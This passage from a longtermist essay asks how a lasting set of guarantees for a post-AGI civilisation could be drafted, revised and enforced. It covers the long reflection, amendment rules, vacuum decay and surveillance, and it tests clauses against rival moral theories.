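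The leading country would have to accept all this while it still had a chance of winning everything. MacAskill argues that it should, because 80 per cent of a very large pie is better than an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie. The expected amount is the same, so the argument works for a leader that values each additional galaxy less than the last, but not for one that wants as many galaxies as possible. Other countries may need to bargain with a leader of the second kind. They can for now, because it cannot build its AI without parts of the chip supply chain that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control, and replacing those parts would take years.

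## How could a floor keep deliberation open, including about itself?

Limits on chips and energy would need revising every few years, and the drafters of a floor might also be wrong about the parts they meant to keep forever. One response is to fix very little until humanity has had time to think. The philosopher Toby Ord set out a three-phase strategy for this in *The Precipice* (2020), which *What is existential security?* quotes. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. It then spends a long time working out what it wants, a period Ord calls the long reflection. It sets about achieving its potential only after that.

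Ord expects the reflection to take centuries or more. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reprints early interviews in which MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years. He compares this to thinking before choosing a career. If civilisation lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of it as seven hours of an eighty-year life.

The proposal requires safety, delay and free debate. For safety, Ord prefers the smallest set of binding international rules that could stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. The proposal would delay steps such as settling other stars and making any set of values permanent, and Ord adds genetically improving human biology to the list. For free debate, MacAskill wants free speech, fairly free migration, and rules that discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in office. Ord points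 out that truth is only one of the things that help an idea spread, but that it matters more where people argue rigorously.

MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell obedient AIs to find out what is right and then do it. He wanted AIs to supply arguments while humans made the judgements, at least at first.

A clause based on this could forbid anyone from sending settlers beyond the solar system or making further values permanent until a stated majority agreed. It would protect everyone's freedom to argue for any position, including repeal of the clause. Drafters could also give AIs the aim of keeping deliberation open. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill suggests that AIs might have the very broad goal of a world in which power is widely distributed, AIs are not in charge, and people can reflect.

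Such a clause would not be enough by itself. In an article that MichaelA quotes, Lukas Gloor observes that if careful altruists who are willing to change their minds control the future, they will already have averted most terrible outcomes. He worries more that a point of no return will come before such people are in control. This is a good reason to ban extreme suffering from the start rather than wait for the reflection to recommend it.

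### Hanson's world government

In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, Robin Hanson argues that many small choices ordinarily add up, within a few decades, to practically irreversible changes. Nobody decided that whole cities should depend on cars, for example, but rebuilding them now would be hugely expensive. Preventing all such change for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thinks such coordination would deserve the name "world government".

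A participant in the discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replied that a long reflection could allow changes that are extremely hard to reverse and bar only those that are irreversible in principle. Hanson answered that reversibility is a matter of cost, and that if any cost is acceptable, perhaps only extinction is irreversible. He is right that there is no sharp line, but a few acts are clearly irreversible. Once a self-copying probe has left for another galaxy at the highest speed physics allows, no ship can catch it, however much is spent. A clause that banned a few such acts would need inspectors at launch sites, but not a government that supervised city planning.

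Hanson also worries that the reflection might never end. People would get used to a static world of debate, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, asks why a society that had managed 10,000 years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop. Some defenders reply that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction. That may be true, but drafters can avoid the problem simply by making the delay end on a fixed date unless people vote to extend it.

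Critics have also noticed a circularity, according to *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reflection is supposed to inform irreversible decisions about space, global governance and cognitive enhancement, but nearly eliminating existential risk would almost certainly require making those decisions first. This seems correct, and it means people would have to draft at least part of a floor before they had done the thinking, so they would need good ways to correct it later.

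### Growth, competition and speed

Goldstein and Salib object to the long reflection because liberal societies grow, and growth changes everything else. At 3 per cent a year, an economy becomes about 370 times larger in two centuries. A society that wanted to spend those centuries preparing for such changes would first have to prevent them, perhaps by banning AI development and space settlement. If the long reflection only means that people keep debating their values, liberal societies have been doing that for centuries, and Goldstein and Salib are unsure what supporters of the idea want to add. Alternatively, a superintelligence could do the reflecting in an hour. If most people rejected its conclusions, society could force everyone to obey, which would be illiberal, or let the AI argue its case like anyone else, which might have little effect.

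Their argument about growth is weaker against a clause that delays only interstellar settlement. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much. Energy use could therefore grow by 3 per cent a year for about a thousand years before anyone needed another star. At 30 per cent a year, it could grow for little more than a century, and many people would then want to end the delay.

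Their dilemma about AI is harder to escape. MacAskill's early interviews favour the liberal option, in which the AI can only persuade. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) instead proposes handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values shift as they consider moral arguments. That would keep deliberation open, but the AIs would do the deliberating.

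*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that a society without growth or competition would get worse at thinking. In war and commerce, people suffer for misunderstanding the world. Without that pressure, ideas might spread because they were fun to believe or because doubting them carried a stigma. If the economy stopped growing, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and many would use moral arguments to win resources.

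The essay also describes a conflict between two of MacAskill's conditions. He wants free migration partly because where people choose to live is evidence of which societies are better. But he also considers limiting each country's population so that none can dominate the rest. A popular country at its limit would have to turn people away, and their choices would no longer show up in the migration figures. This is a good reason to delay only a few specific acts and leave trade, growth and migration alone.

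AI might shorten the delay. *For A Deep Reflection* says that Ord never meant his proposal to be exact, and argues that AI-assisted thinking might achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand. A commenter replied that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against the world. If each step is 99 per cent reliable, a chain of a hundred steps has only a 37 per cent chance of containing no mistake. Small communities could test some moral ideas by living by them, but only at human speed.

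### Ways to correct a floor

Any method of revising a floor can make it too easy or too hard to change.

| Method | If change is too easy | If change is too hard |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | One failed vote ends a vital protection | Renewal becomes a formality |
| Amendment by a large majority | A brief or manufactured majority rewrites the clause | A small minority protects a mistake |
| Updates to enforcing AIs | Somebody captures the source of the updates | The AIs go on enforcing an error |
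| Additions only | The list grows until it settles how everyone lives | New dangers stay legal |

Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire. In a letter that Forethought quotes, he told James Madison that the earth belongs to the living generation and that every constitution "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". He took the number from mortality tables, which suggested that about half of the adults alive at any time would be dead 19 years later. His reasoning depends on people dying. If people stop ageing, those who passed a law could still be voting to renew it a million years later. Calendar time also matters less to digital minds, which would experience 19 years in a week if they ran a thousand times faster than humans.

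Expiry dates can help people reach an agreement. The countries that founded Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating definitive ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. MacAskill reports that starting with interim agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

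But a guarantee that must be repeatedly renewed by vote will eventually lapse. If each renewal has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a guarantee put to a vote every twenty years has about a 40 per cent chance of lapsing within a thousand years. It is also common for renewal to become routine. American presidents renewed the national emergency over Iran, and its associated powers, every year for more than four decades.

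A clause that can be amended only by a large majority won't lapse by accident, because it stays in force until people amend it. Goldstein and Salib argue that democracies are good at correcting errors because voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge, without knowing which policy is best. A high threshold for amendment weakens this advantage. Thirteen of the fifty American states can block a constitutional amendment, and the thirteen smallest have less than 5 per cent of the population.

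A low threshold can leave a rule with no force of its own. A critic of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* objects that its treaty would let a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, decide which AI training practices are unsafe. Agreements and constitutions are supposed to limit what the powerful can bargain for, but this treaty would give them whatever they could already demand.

If AIs enforce the floor, someone has to give them any amendments. Forethought's nightwatchman proposal warns that a code that is too broad and too hard to update could end moral progress, while rogue actors could evade a code that is too minimal or rewrite one that is too easy to update. The proposal leaves open who would vote on changes and how.

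Distance makes the problem worse. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. Updates to other galaxies would take far longer, and because the universe is expanding, the most distant settlements would eventually stop receiving them. Their last update would be final unless they could amend the code themselves, and if they could, a cruel settlement could legalise torture.

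The updates Forethought describes all add to the code. A rule that allowed only additions would stop anyone from repealing the ban on torture. However, if voters added one clause a century, the code would have 10,000 new clauses after a million years, and nobody could remove the bad ones. An addition can also defeat an earlier clause without repealing it. For instance, voters could declare that some kind of digital mind is not a person, or forbid criticism of the code.

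### From one month to forever

Expiry dates do little good if the people who benefit from a rule can use each term to secure a longer one. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. If a government's first term lasted ten years and each later term was twice as long as the last, it would have ruled for more than ten million years after twenty terms. Even with a 5 per cent chance of falling in each term, it would have a 36 per cent chance of lasting that long.

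MacAskill (2025) adds in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology to preserve a regime indefinitely, because a group might first secure its own position and only later fix particular laws or values. MacAskill thinks reaching escape velocity is probably already possible.

He hopes that the same process could also work in humanity's favour. If the country that leads in AI paused frontier development for one month, its leaders might then decide that they need another month, and then several more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty that could halt development for decades, though it too would introduce the halt in stages. MacAskill thinks a one-month pause is much easier to achieve, because the leading country could pause alone and keep its lead. Each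 decision to extend the pause would also draw on better information and more capable AI advisers.

His second example is a global constitutional convention, which the leading country would call once somebody had built aligned human-level AI. Representatives of every country would have one month to write a constitution covering matters such as AI rights and resources in space. If they needed longer, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. The process might take months, or thousands of years if people insisted on doing all the reflecting themselves.

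Jacob Watts, commenting on the essay, doubts that the two processes are so similar. A government that wants to stay in power has the same aim in every term, so each success helps the next. The delegates' aims would change as they deliberated, and it is less clear why they would keep choosing more deliberation. He also points out that a series of ever longer constitutions could gradually lead to lock-in, first for a month and then for a year. Another commenter, OscarD, expects people who want faster progress to oppose a one-month pause because they would see it as the start of a very long one.

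Watts's second point is more serious. From outside, a convention that extends its mandate because it needs more time to think looks much like one that extends it because its members enjoy power. Drafters could make the second kind less likely by requiring each country to choose new delegates for every renewal, and by denying the convention command of any AI forces. They could also forbid any term longer than the one before. That would prevent escape velocity, but a thousand-year reflection would then need twelve thousand monthly votes, any one of which could end it.

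### Can a revisable guarantee be permanent?

As *AGI and Lock-in* defines it, lock-in depends on how predictable a clause's fate is, so a clause with an amendment procedure can still be permanent if people are very unlikely to use the procedure against it. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, a clause must face an average risk of repeal of no more than about 1 in 100,000 per century. A clause that expires every twenty years could stay within that limit only if renewal were practically certain, and then the expiry date would make almost no difference.

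Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity, but its last article lets the German people replace the whole document. Even without that article they could start a revolution, which has always been the last resort against laws meant to be permanent. A superintelligent enforcer could make revolution impossible. The floor could then be replaced only if its drafters had included a legal way to do it.

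A high threshold for repeal and no expiry date is the best compromise for the few clauses that people need to rely on for a very long time. It works only while people are free to argue for repeal and officials count the votes honestly, so those two protections should be at least as hard to remove as any other clause. If a majority could ban arguments for repeal, it could make every mistake in the floor permanent without amending anything else.

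## What happens when preventing catastrophe conflicts with permanent freedoms?

Someone who argues for repealing a ban on a weapon may have to explain how the weapon works. If the weapon is easy enough to build, the explanation could be as dangerous as the repeal. In that case, a floor cannot fully guarantee both free debate and safety from catastrophe. The same problem arises with other freedoms.

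Suppose any group, anywhere, could destroy or torture people on a vast scale, and nobody could stop it once it had begun. Prevention would have to cover every group before it acted. The disaster could start in a private computer that nobody may inspect, in a colony that makes all its own laws, or on a ship that left without supervision. The conflict with permanent freedoms is this severe only if small groups can gain such power and outsiders can't contain the damage.

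### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion with only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and a few people would have destroyed cities out of curiosity.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as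 the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable in this way, which would mean over 8,000 people today. Halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because one user is enough if the weapon is sufficiently powerful. He therefore concludes that a general solution requires extremely effective policing and global governance. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

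### Which dangers could spread through the universe?

Settling other planets would protect humanity from a nuclear war on Earth, but some dangers might destroy a civilisation of any size. Jordan Stone (2025) lists ten of them in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. He is certain that self-replicating machines and superintelligence are possible, but less certain that either could destroy a whole galactic civilisation. He gives vacuum decay a 50 per cent chance of being possible. He gives 20 per cent to strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact, and 10 per cent each to time travel, changes to the constants of physics, runaway particle decay and collisions with other universes. The remaining dangers are hostile aliens and the collapse of society or its values. Stone suspects he has named fewer than half of the real dangers.

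The threat from self-replicating weapons depends on whether attackers have the advantage in space. Stone thought they did in 2025, but in *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026) he expected defenders to have it. djbinder (2026), in *(Don't fear) the strangelet*, argues that strange matter would be hard to make and that no super-weapons exist between the nuclear bomb and vacuum decay. If both are right, the case for policing the whole universe depends mostly on vacuum decay and on dangers nobody has thought of yet.

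Physicists disagree about vacuum decay. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, surveyed 105 experts and received 20 replies. On average, respondents gave a 45.6 per cent chance that our vacuum is metastable, meaning that it could decay into a lower-energy state. Six answered 50 per cent, often to mean that nobody can know. The survey also asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven said there was no chance, and five put the chance at 90 per cent or more. The paper reports an average of 18.8 per cent, although the individual answers it describes would average at least 25 per cent.

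Some of those who answered zero argued that natural events would have triggered the decay already. *Destroying the universe* (2026) replies that cosmic rays have caused violent collisions between two particles without triggering decay, but that the precisely arranged collisions of many particles that decay would probably require have never occurred naturally. Those who answered near 100 per cent argued that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics allow. This claim is too strong, because those laws allow a black hole heavier than the observable universe, but nobody could gather enough matter to make one.

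*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay deliberately at about 25 per cent. Doing so might take less than a kilojoule of energy, roughly enough to warm a cup of water by one degree, but a great many Higgs bosons would have to converge on one point in exactly the right quantum state. Producing even one in a suitable state might take an accelerator 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon.

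### One chance in a billion, a billion times

Suppose a civilisation settles a billion star systems, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of ever causing a universal disaster. If the systems are independent, the chance that none of them causes one is 0.999999999 to the power of a billion, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. If the one-in-a-billion chance applied to each century instead of all time, the chance of at least one disaster would pass 99.99 per cent within a thousand years.

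The table shows how much the answer depends on independence.

| Assumption | A billion systems | A trillion systems |
|---|---|---|
| Every system is independent | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Systems form 1,000 groups, and all members of a group behave alike | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| All systems behave alike | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| Systems are independent, but there is only a 25% chance that physics allows the disaster | 16% | 25% |

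Making every system behave alike looks very safe in the table only because the table assumes that the shared design has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. A shared flaw with a 1 per cent chance of causing disaster would make the total risk 1 per cent, however many systems there were. Systems could also behave alike because they shared values, without anybody imposing a design. Stone considers this one of the strongest reasons to be less alarmed, because advanced societies would only have to agree not to destroy the universe.

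If physics forbids vacuum decay, even a trillion reckless colonies can't cause it. The last row matters because many discussions overlook this and treat disaster as statistically certain.

The calculation also assumes that harm spreads. If a disaster destroys only the system that causes it, having a billion systems makes survival far more likely, because all of them would have to fail. *Space settlement and the time of perils* argues that even if a hostile superintelligence broadcast messages to trick other worlds, some would cut off communication and survive. Torture does not spread either, so a one-in-a-billion chance per system would mean about one cruel system on average. Its victims would suffer no less, but it would not threaten everyone else.

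Even vacuum decay would not reach everything, because the universe is expanding. *Destroying the universe* models settlers who spread at the speed of light, with some galaxies triggering decay as soon as they are settled. If one event occurs on average, about 5 per cent of galaxies are lost in the model. Most galaxies are far away, so the typical event happens late and has little time to spread. With a hundred events, about 88 per cent are lost. If settlers travel noticeably slower than light, the destruction can catch up with them and almost nothing may survive.

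### Private computers

Bostrom describes an extreme form of inspection that he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI analyses the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, a human officer can question the wearer or send a drone. At $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom thinks that if a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens would be a delinquent member of the international community, even if its constitution guaranteed privacy. He acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone afraid to seem unconventional, and he gives no overall verdict on it.

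Mistakes could also harm many people. Bostrom expects that after several cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, that ratio would allow wrongly jailing up to one innocent person in 10,000, or 800,000 people in a population of eight billion. A false alarm would do much less harm if it led only to a visit from an inspector.

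How much an enforcer needs to see depends on what it has to prevent. Forethought would allow laxer checks for less serious rules, since a few people evading galactic taxes would not be catastrophic. A giant accelerator is hard to hide, so a nightwatchman could look for one by watching large industrial sites. But someone can torture a digital mind on any computer able to run one, so enforcing a complete ban on torture would intrude on privacy much more than preventing vacuum decay would. Forethought's narrower ban on astronomical suffering avoids part of this problem, because suffering on that scale should require large computers.

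Bostrom and Shulman propose an AI inspector that remembers only violations, which would reduce the intrusion. Its source code could be public so that anyone could verify how it works. Jacob Watts, quoted by Stone, imagines a monitor that instantly deletes anything irrelevant and can only alert others. With that limit on its power, a corrupted monitor couldn't attack anyone, though it could still raise false alarms or stay silent.

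Publishing the code helps only if a computer's owner can confirm that the inspector is running it. Bostrom and Shulman also point out that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. An inspector that finds an encrypted program must either ignore it or demand the key, and a right to demand keys would end the most reliable form of privacy people have.

Another danger is that the list of violations will grow. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that minimum-wage rules and laws on gambling, prostitution and drugs might eventually apply inside computers, once most people live and work there. A perfectly discreet inspector could enforce all of these, and its discretion would protect people from gossip and blackmail but not from an overbearing government. The floor would therefore have to limit what the inspector may look for as well as what it may remember.

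### Dangerous research

Banning all research would prevent every new weapon, but Bostrom argues that the resulting permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe. He prefers to restrict a few lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make nuclear weapons cheaper while saving little on nuclear power. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines.

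The hardest case is a discovery so dangerous that officials can't explain why they banned it. In Bostrom's example of easy nuclear weapons, the government closes physics departments without giving the real reason. Students who have lost their field speculate about why, and eventually some of them guess correctly. Secrecy also prevents the public from judging whether the ban is justified. A partial remedy would be to show the evidence to a rotating panel of independent scientists who could end the ban, although each new member might leak the secret.

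A ban on studying vacuum decay would be especially unwise, because research could show that nobody has to prevent it. The survey's respondents said that progress depends mainly on better theories of particle physics, and some wanted more precise measurements of the Higgs boson. Stopping research would make the uncertainty that justified the surveillance permanent. A rule could instead leave theoretical work unrestricted and require a licence for enormous accelerators. This would not work for an engineered virus if publishing the recipe removed the only obstacle to making it.

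Fear of restrictions can also distort the evidence. Some physicists declined to take the survey because they worried that journalists would use the results to suggest that existing colliders are dangerous. Stone and colleagues speculate that the same worry led some respondents to underestimate the risk.

### Ships that want to leave alone

The duty to carry an enforcer still lets people leave any particular community, but not the system of enforcement itself, so people who distrusted that system would have nowhere to go. Stone considers several kinds of galactic enforcer and worries that one able to monitor communications, draw borders and eliminate actors that expand too far would be in "deep tension with free will".

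A right to leave alone might be compatible with safety if the ship were slow. A ship travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would take about 424 years to reach the nearest star, so one travelling at half the speed of light could leave four centuries later and still arrive first. Stone expects that later missions could catch early ones in this way, but warns that settlers who had already arrived might be able to defend their system. Dissenters could therefore be given a head start without being permanently exempt once they arrived.

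Alternatively, a community could accept a limit on its energy in return for fewer inspections. Stone discusses limiting every actor to less than the resources needed to cause a universal disaster. But nobody knows whether triggering vacuum decay would take the energy of one star or of a whole galaxy, and several communities could secretly combine their resources. The limit also wouldn't prevent torture, which needs far less energy.

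### Which clause should win?

A floor needs some rule for deciding such conflicts, and the table applies four possible rules to the cases above.

| Rule | Private computers | Dangerous research | Departing ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention always wins | Inspectors search anything | Officials ban any subject that might lead to a weapon | None leaves without an enforcer |
| Liberty always wins | Inspectors need the owner's consent | Anyone can study and publish anything | Anyone can leave alone |
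| Thresholds | Inspectors search where the danger is great enough | Officials ban only work that could cause mass death | Slow ships can leave alone |
| Narrow enforcement | Inspectors report only listed violations | Theory is free, but some equipment needs a licence | The enforcer comes too, but ignores everything outside its code |

If preventing catastrophe always takes priority over freedoms, no freedom is safe, because almost any intrusion might reduce the risk slightly. The rule would require searching a billion homes even if doing so lowered the chance of disaster by only one in a trillion. It might also defeat itself, since the surveillance system could become a permanent tyranny. Stone wants a governance system that can identify and observe every route to disaster and cannot be overthrown. He says this is close to a description of God and admits it has "very authoritarian vibes".

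If liberty always takes priority over preventing catastrophe, the owner of a computer can keep inspectors out while he tortures the minds inside it. Those minds have liberties too, so the rule doesn't protect liberty consistently. But it would prevent governments from using a remote danger as an excuse to search their critics.

Thresholds avoid both extremes. Bostrom sets his at the level of devastation that he thinks could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic prevention, which today would be about 1.2 billion deaths. A threshold for action also needs a probability, and drafters could easily make the mistake of applying it to each group separately. Suppose officials may intervene only against a group with at least a 1 per cent chance of causing such a disaster. If a hundred independent groups each had a 0.9 per cent chance, officials could not intervene against any of them, yet the chance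 that at least one would cause a disaster would be about 60 per cent. The threshold should therefore apply to the total risk from everyone doing a certain kind of work.

States that wait until the danger crosses the threshold may also act too late. Bostrom warns that a discovery could leave only hours or days to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. He suggests that states could build the system in advance without using it to its full extent. That would spare people much of the intrusion, but anyone who seized control of the system could quickly use it to impose a police state.

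Narrow enforcement would do the least damage if people could trust it to stay narrow, and Forethought supports the nightwatchman only on that condition. Forethought says that nobody should trust any present government with so much power, because technology for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects engineers will eventually be able to build provably secure AI with a precisely specified remit. But a proof that an AI follows its code would not show that the code was wise, or that "astronomical suffering" meant what its drafters intended.

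The best rule probably combines thresholds with narrow enforcement. Prevention would override a freedom only where a kind of activity posed a large total risk that nobody could contain afterwards, and inspectors would look only for that activity. In every other conflict, the freedom would take priority. Torture would need its own threshold, based on how badly the victims suffer rather than how many there are, since they can't protect themselves.

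The surveillance could also end once galaxies lose contact, if the nightwatchmen then switched themselves off, as Forethought suggests. A commenter on Stone's 2025 essay expects our group of galaxies to become isolated in 100 to 150 billion years. Forethought argues that the vast majority of lives might come after the separation, so only a small fraction of people would live under surveillance. But most of the possible victims of torture would then live after the separation too, with no nightwatchman to protect them. To protect them, a ban on torture would have to keep its inspectors, including those who look inside private computers.

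## Which clauses survive a test against rival moral theories?

A floor has to last among people who disagree deeply about morality. For example, someone who thinks preventing agony matters more than anything else would support inspecting private computers for billions of years, but someone who thinks nobody may search another person's property without permission would object. Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell whether a rule could survive such disagreement.

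### Four tests

John Rawls asked whether people with different religions and philosophies could each find their own reasons to support the same principles. He called such agreement an overlapping consensus and, in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, contrasted it with "a mere modus vivendi", a truce that rests on self-interest and lasts only while circumstances favour it. The difference matters for a floor because AGI could change the balance of power very quickly. A country that accepts a cap on power only because it can't yet win will drop the cap once it can. Rawls's test shows whether a clause would be stable, but a stable clause could still be wrong.

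The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* distinguishes "consensus" theorists, who want everyone to support a rule for shared reasons, from "convergence" theorists, who are satisfied if people support it for unrelated reasons. A floor for all of humanity could hardly meet the stricter consensus standard.

Under T. M. Scanlon's test, a rule fails if anyone could reasonably reject the principles behind it. Finneron-Burns applied this test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on contractualism, to extinction. On the usual reading, it means comparing complaints one person at a time. A prisoner has a far stronger complaint against a rule that permits her torture than anyone has against a visit from an inspector, even if a billion more people dislike inspectors. The test therefore gives strong support to protections for individuals, but less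 to clauses that mainly benefit people who might never exist.

The other two tests are for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. One is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends at length. The drafters give each theory a probability, score every option under each theory, and choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average. This accounts for how much is at stake as well as how likely each theory is. But the scores must share a common scale, and there is no accepted way to compare breaking an absolute prohibition with losing some amount of happiness.

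The alternative is a moral parliament, which Bostrom (2009) sketched as a metaphor. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops it further. Each theory is assigned imaginary delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain before voting. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions.

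In Newberry and Ord's example, a woman called Kira is choosing her dinner. Of her hundred delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and favour the pork pie. Another 30 also count the welfare of pigs, 10 count clams as well, and 20 think that eating pork is always forbidden. Few delegates like lentil curry best, but no delegate strongly objects to it, so they would probably choose it over the pie and the linguine with clams. Drafters could use a parliament to find clauses that nearly everyone can accept, but they might miss one that a small minority rightly considers essential.

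### Six clauses and seven theories

The table uses a modest version of each clause. Nobody may wipe out humanity or inflict extreme suffering. Everyone owns a quadrillionth of accessible resources and can't sell it. Everyone can leave their community for a refuge. No single actor can overpower all the others. Everyone is free to argue for any change, including repealing the floor.

"Support" means that the theory gives people a reason to want the clause, "tolerance" means that they could accept it, and "objection" means that they have a reason to remove or weaken it. Suffering-focused ethics prioritizes preventing suffering over creating happiness. The capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum judges societies by what people are actually able to do and be. Catholic social teaching represents religious traditions, though other traditions would lead to different answers. Defenders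 of each theory could dispute some of these entries.

| Theory | Survival | No extreme suffering | Minimum share | Right to leave | Cap on power | Free debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Support | Tolerance | Tolerance | Support | Tolerance | Tolerance |
| Person-affecting views | Support | Support | Support | Support | Support | Tolerance |
| Suffering-focused ethics | Objection | Support | Tolerance | Support | Tolerance | Tolerance |
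| Kantian and rights theories | Support | Support | Tolerance | Support | Support | Support |
| Libertarianism | Support | Tolerance | Objection | Support | Objection | Support |
| Capabilities approach | Support | Support | Support | Support | Support | Support |
| Catholic social teaching | Support | Support | Support | Tolerance | Support | Tolerance |

The objection to the survival clause comes from people who think no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. If they are right, an empty universe is better than one with a trillion happy people and a single torture victim, and protecting humanity makes more victims likely. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, point out a similar problem for the view that justice is only the absence of injustice, since extinction would end all injustice. They expect many readers to take this as a reason to reject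 that view of justice.

Total utilitarians tolerate the ban on extreme suffering but do not fully endorse it, because they would allow torture if it produced more happiness than it destroyed. They also have mixed feelings about a cap on power. They would prefer a utilitarian dictator to any cap, but they cannot be sure that the dictator would be a utilitarian. Suffering-focused people face a similar choice, because a dominant power could use its reach either to stop cruelty or to inflict it.

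Libertarians object to the minimum share because its owner can't sell it, and to the cap because it might take away wealth that someone acquired fairly. A limit on private armies would bother them less. They don't want to permit torture, but many would want an exception for people who consent, and they would dislike the inspectors. The Catholic Church has officially accepted religious freedom since 1965, but it treats marriage vows as binding for life.

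Free debate has weak support for a different reason. Anyone who is certain of a moral theory has nothing to learn from debate about values, except perhaps how to apply the theory, so this clause appeals most to people who suspect they might be wrong.

The ban on extreme suffering, the right to leave and free debate meet no outright objections. The right to leave has the most support, but would have less if the clause also made outside teaching compulsory.

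### Accepting a rule without making it permanent

Kantians can support a clause and still oppose making it permanent. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, Immanuel Kant argued that no generation may bind the next to doctrines it cannot correct, and he called the attempt a crime against human nature. He was writing about churches, but the argument applies equally to a floor. Sen has refused to endorse any fixed list of capabilities because he wants each society to work out its own in public debate. For similar reasons, Schmidt and Barrett suggest making institutions "better at getting better" instead of following a blueprint.

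People with person-affecting views may want a clause to protect everyone now alive but see less reason to extend it to those who come later. However, Schmidt and Barrett report that many political philosophers think we at least owe it to future people not to create them in conditions that violate their rights. This view supports a lasting ban on creating miserable minds.

Permanence is easiest to justify for the ban on extreme suffering, because agony will be just as bad for whoever feels it in a million years. Kant's argument also supports permanently protecting free debate, since later generations need it to correct everything else. It is much harder to justify fixing the share of resources at a quadrillionth forever.

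### A vote on survival

An example shows how much can depend on the choice of test. Suppose the drafters have already banned extreme suffering and now have to choose a survival clause. They give a 40 per cent probability to total utilitarianism, 50 per cent to a person-affecting view and 10 per cent to a suffering-focused view. They can adopt the species clause (some humans must always exist), the living-people clause (nobody may kill people or replace them by force) or no survival clause.

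In this example, which uses invented scores, the total utilitarians doubt that machines can be happy, so they like the species clause best. The person-affecting delegates prefer the living-people clause because it would never force anyone to have children. The suffering-focused delegates want no clause, but they prefer the living-people clause to the species clause because it lets humanity die out peacefully.

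| Option | Total utilitarian (40%) | Person-affecting (50%) | Suffering-focused (10%) | Weighted average | Average if suffering-focused scores are 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species clause | 10 | 5 | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Living-people clause | 9 | 10 | 6 | 9.2 | 68.6 |
| No clause | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 100 |

At first, the living-people clause has the highest expected choiceworthiness. But the suffering-focused delegates might say that the scale is wrong, because a hundred times as much is at stake if their theory is true. Having no clause then becomes the best option, even though the drafters think there is a 90 per cent chance that it is the worst. Multiplying the suffering-focused scores by 22 is enough to change the result. If the theory's probability were only one in a million, its stakes would have to be about 2.4 million times larger to change the result, but someone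 who feared astronomical suffering could easily claim that they were.

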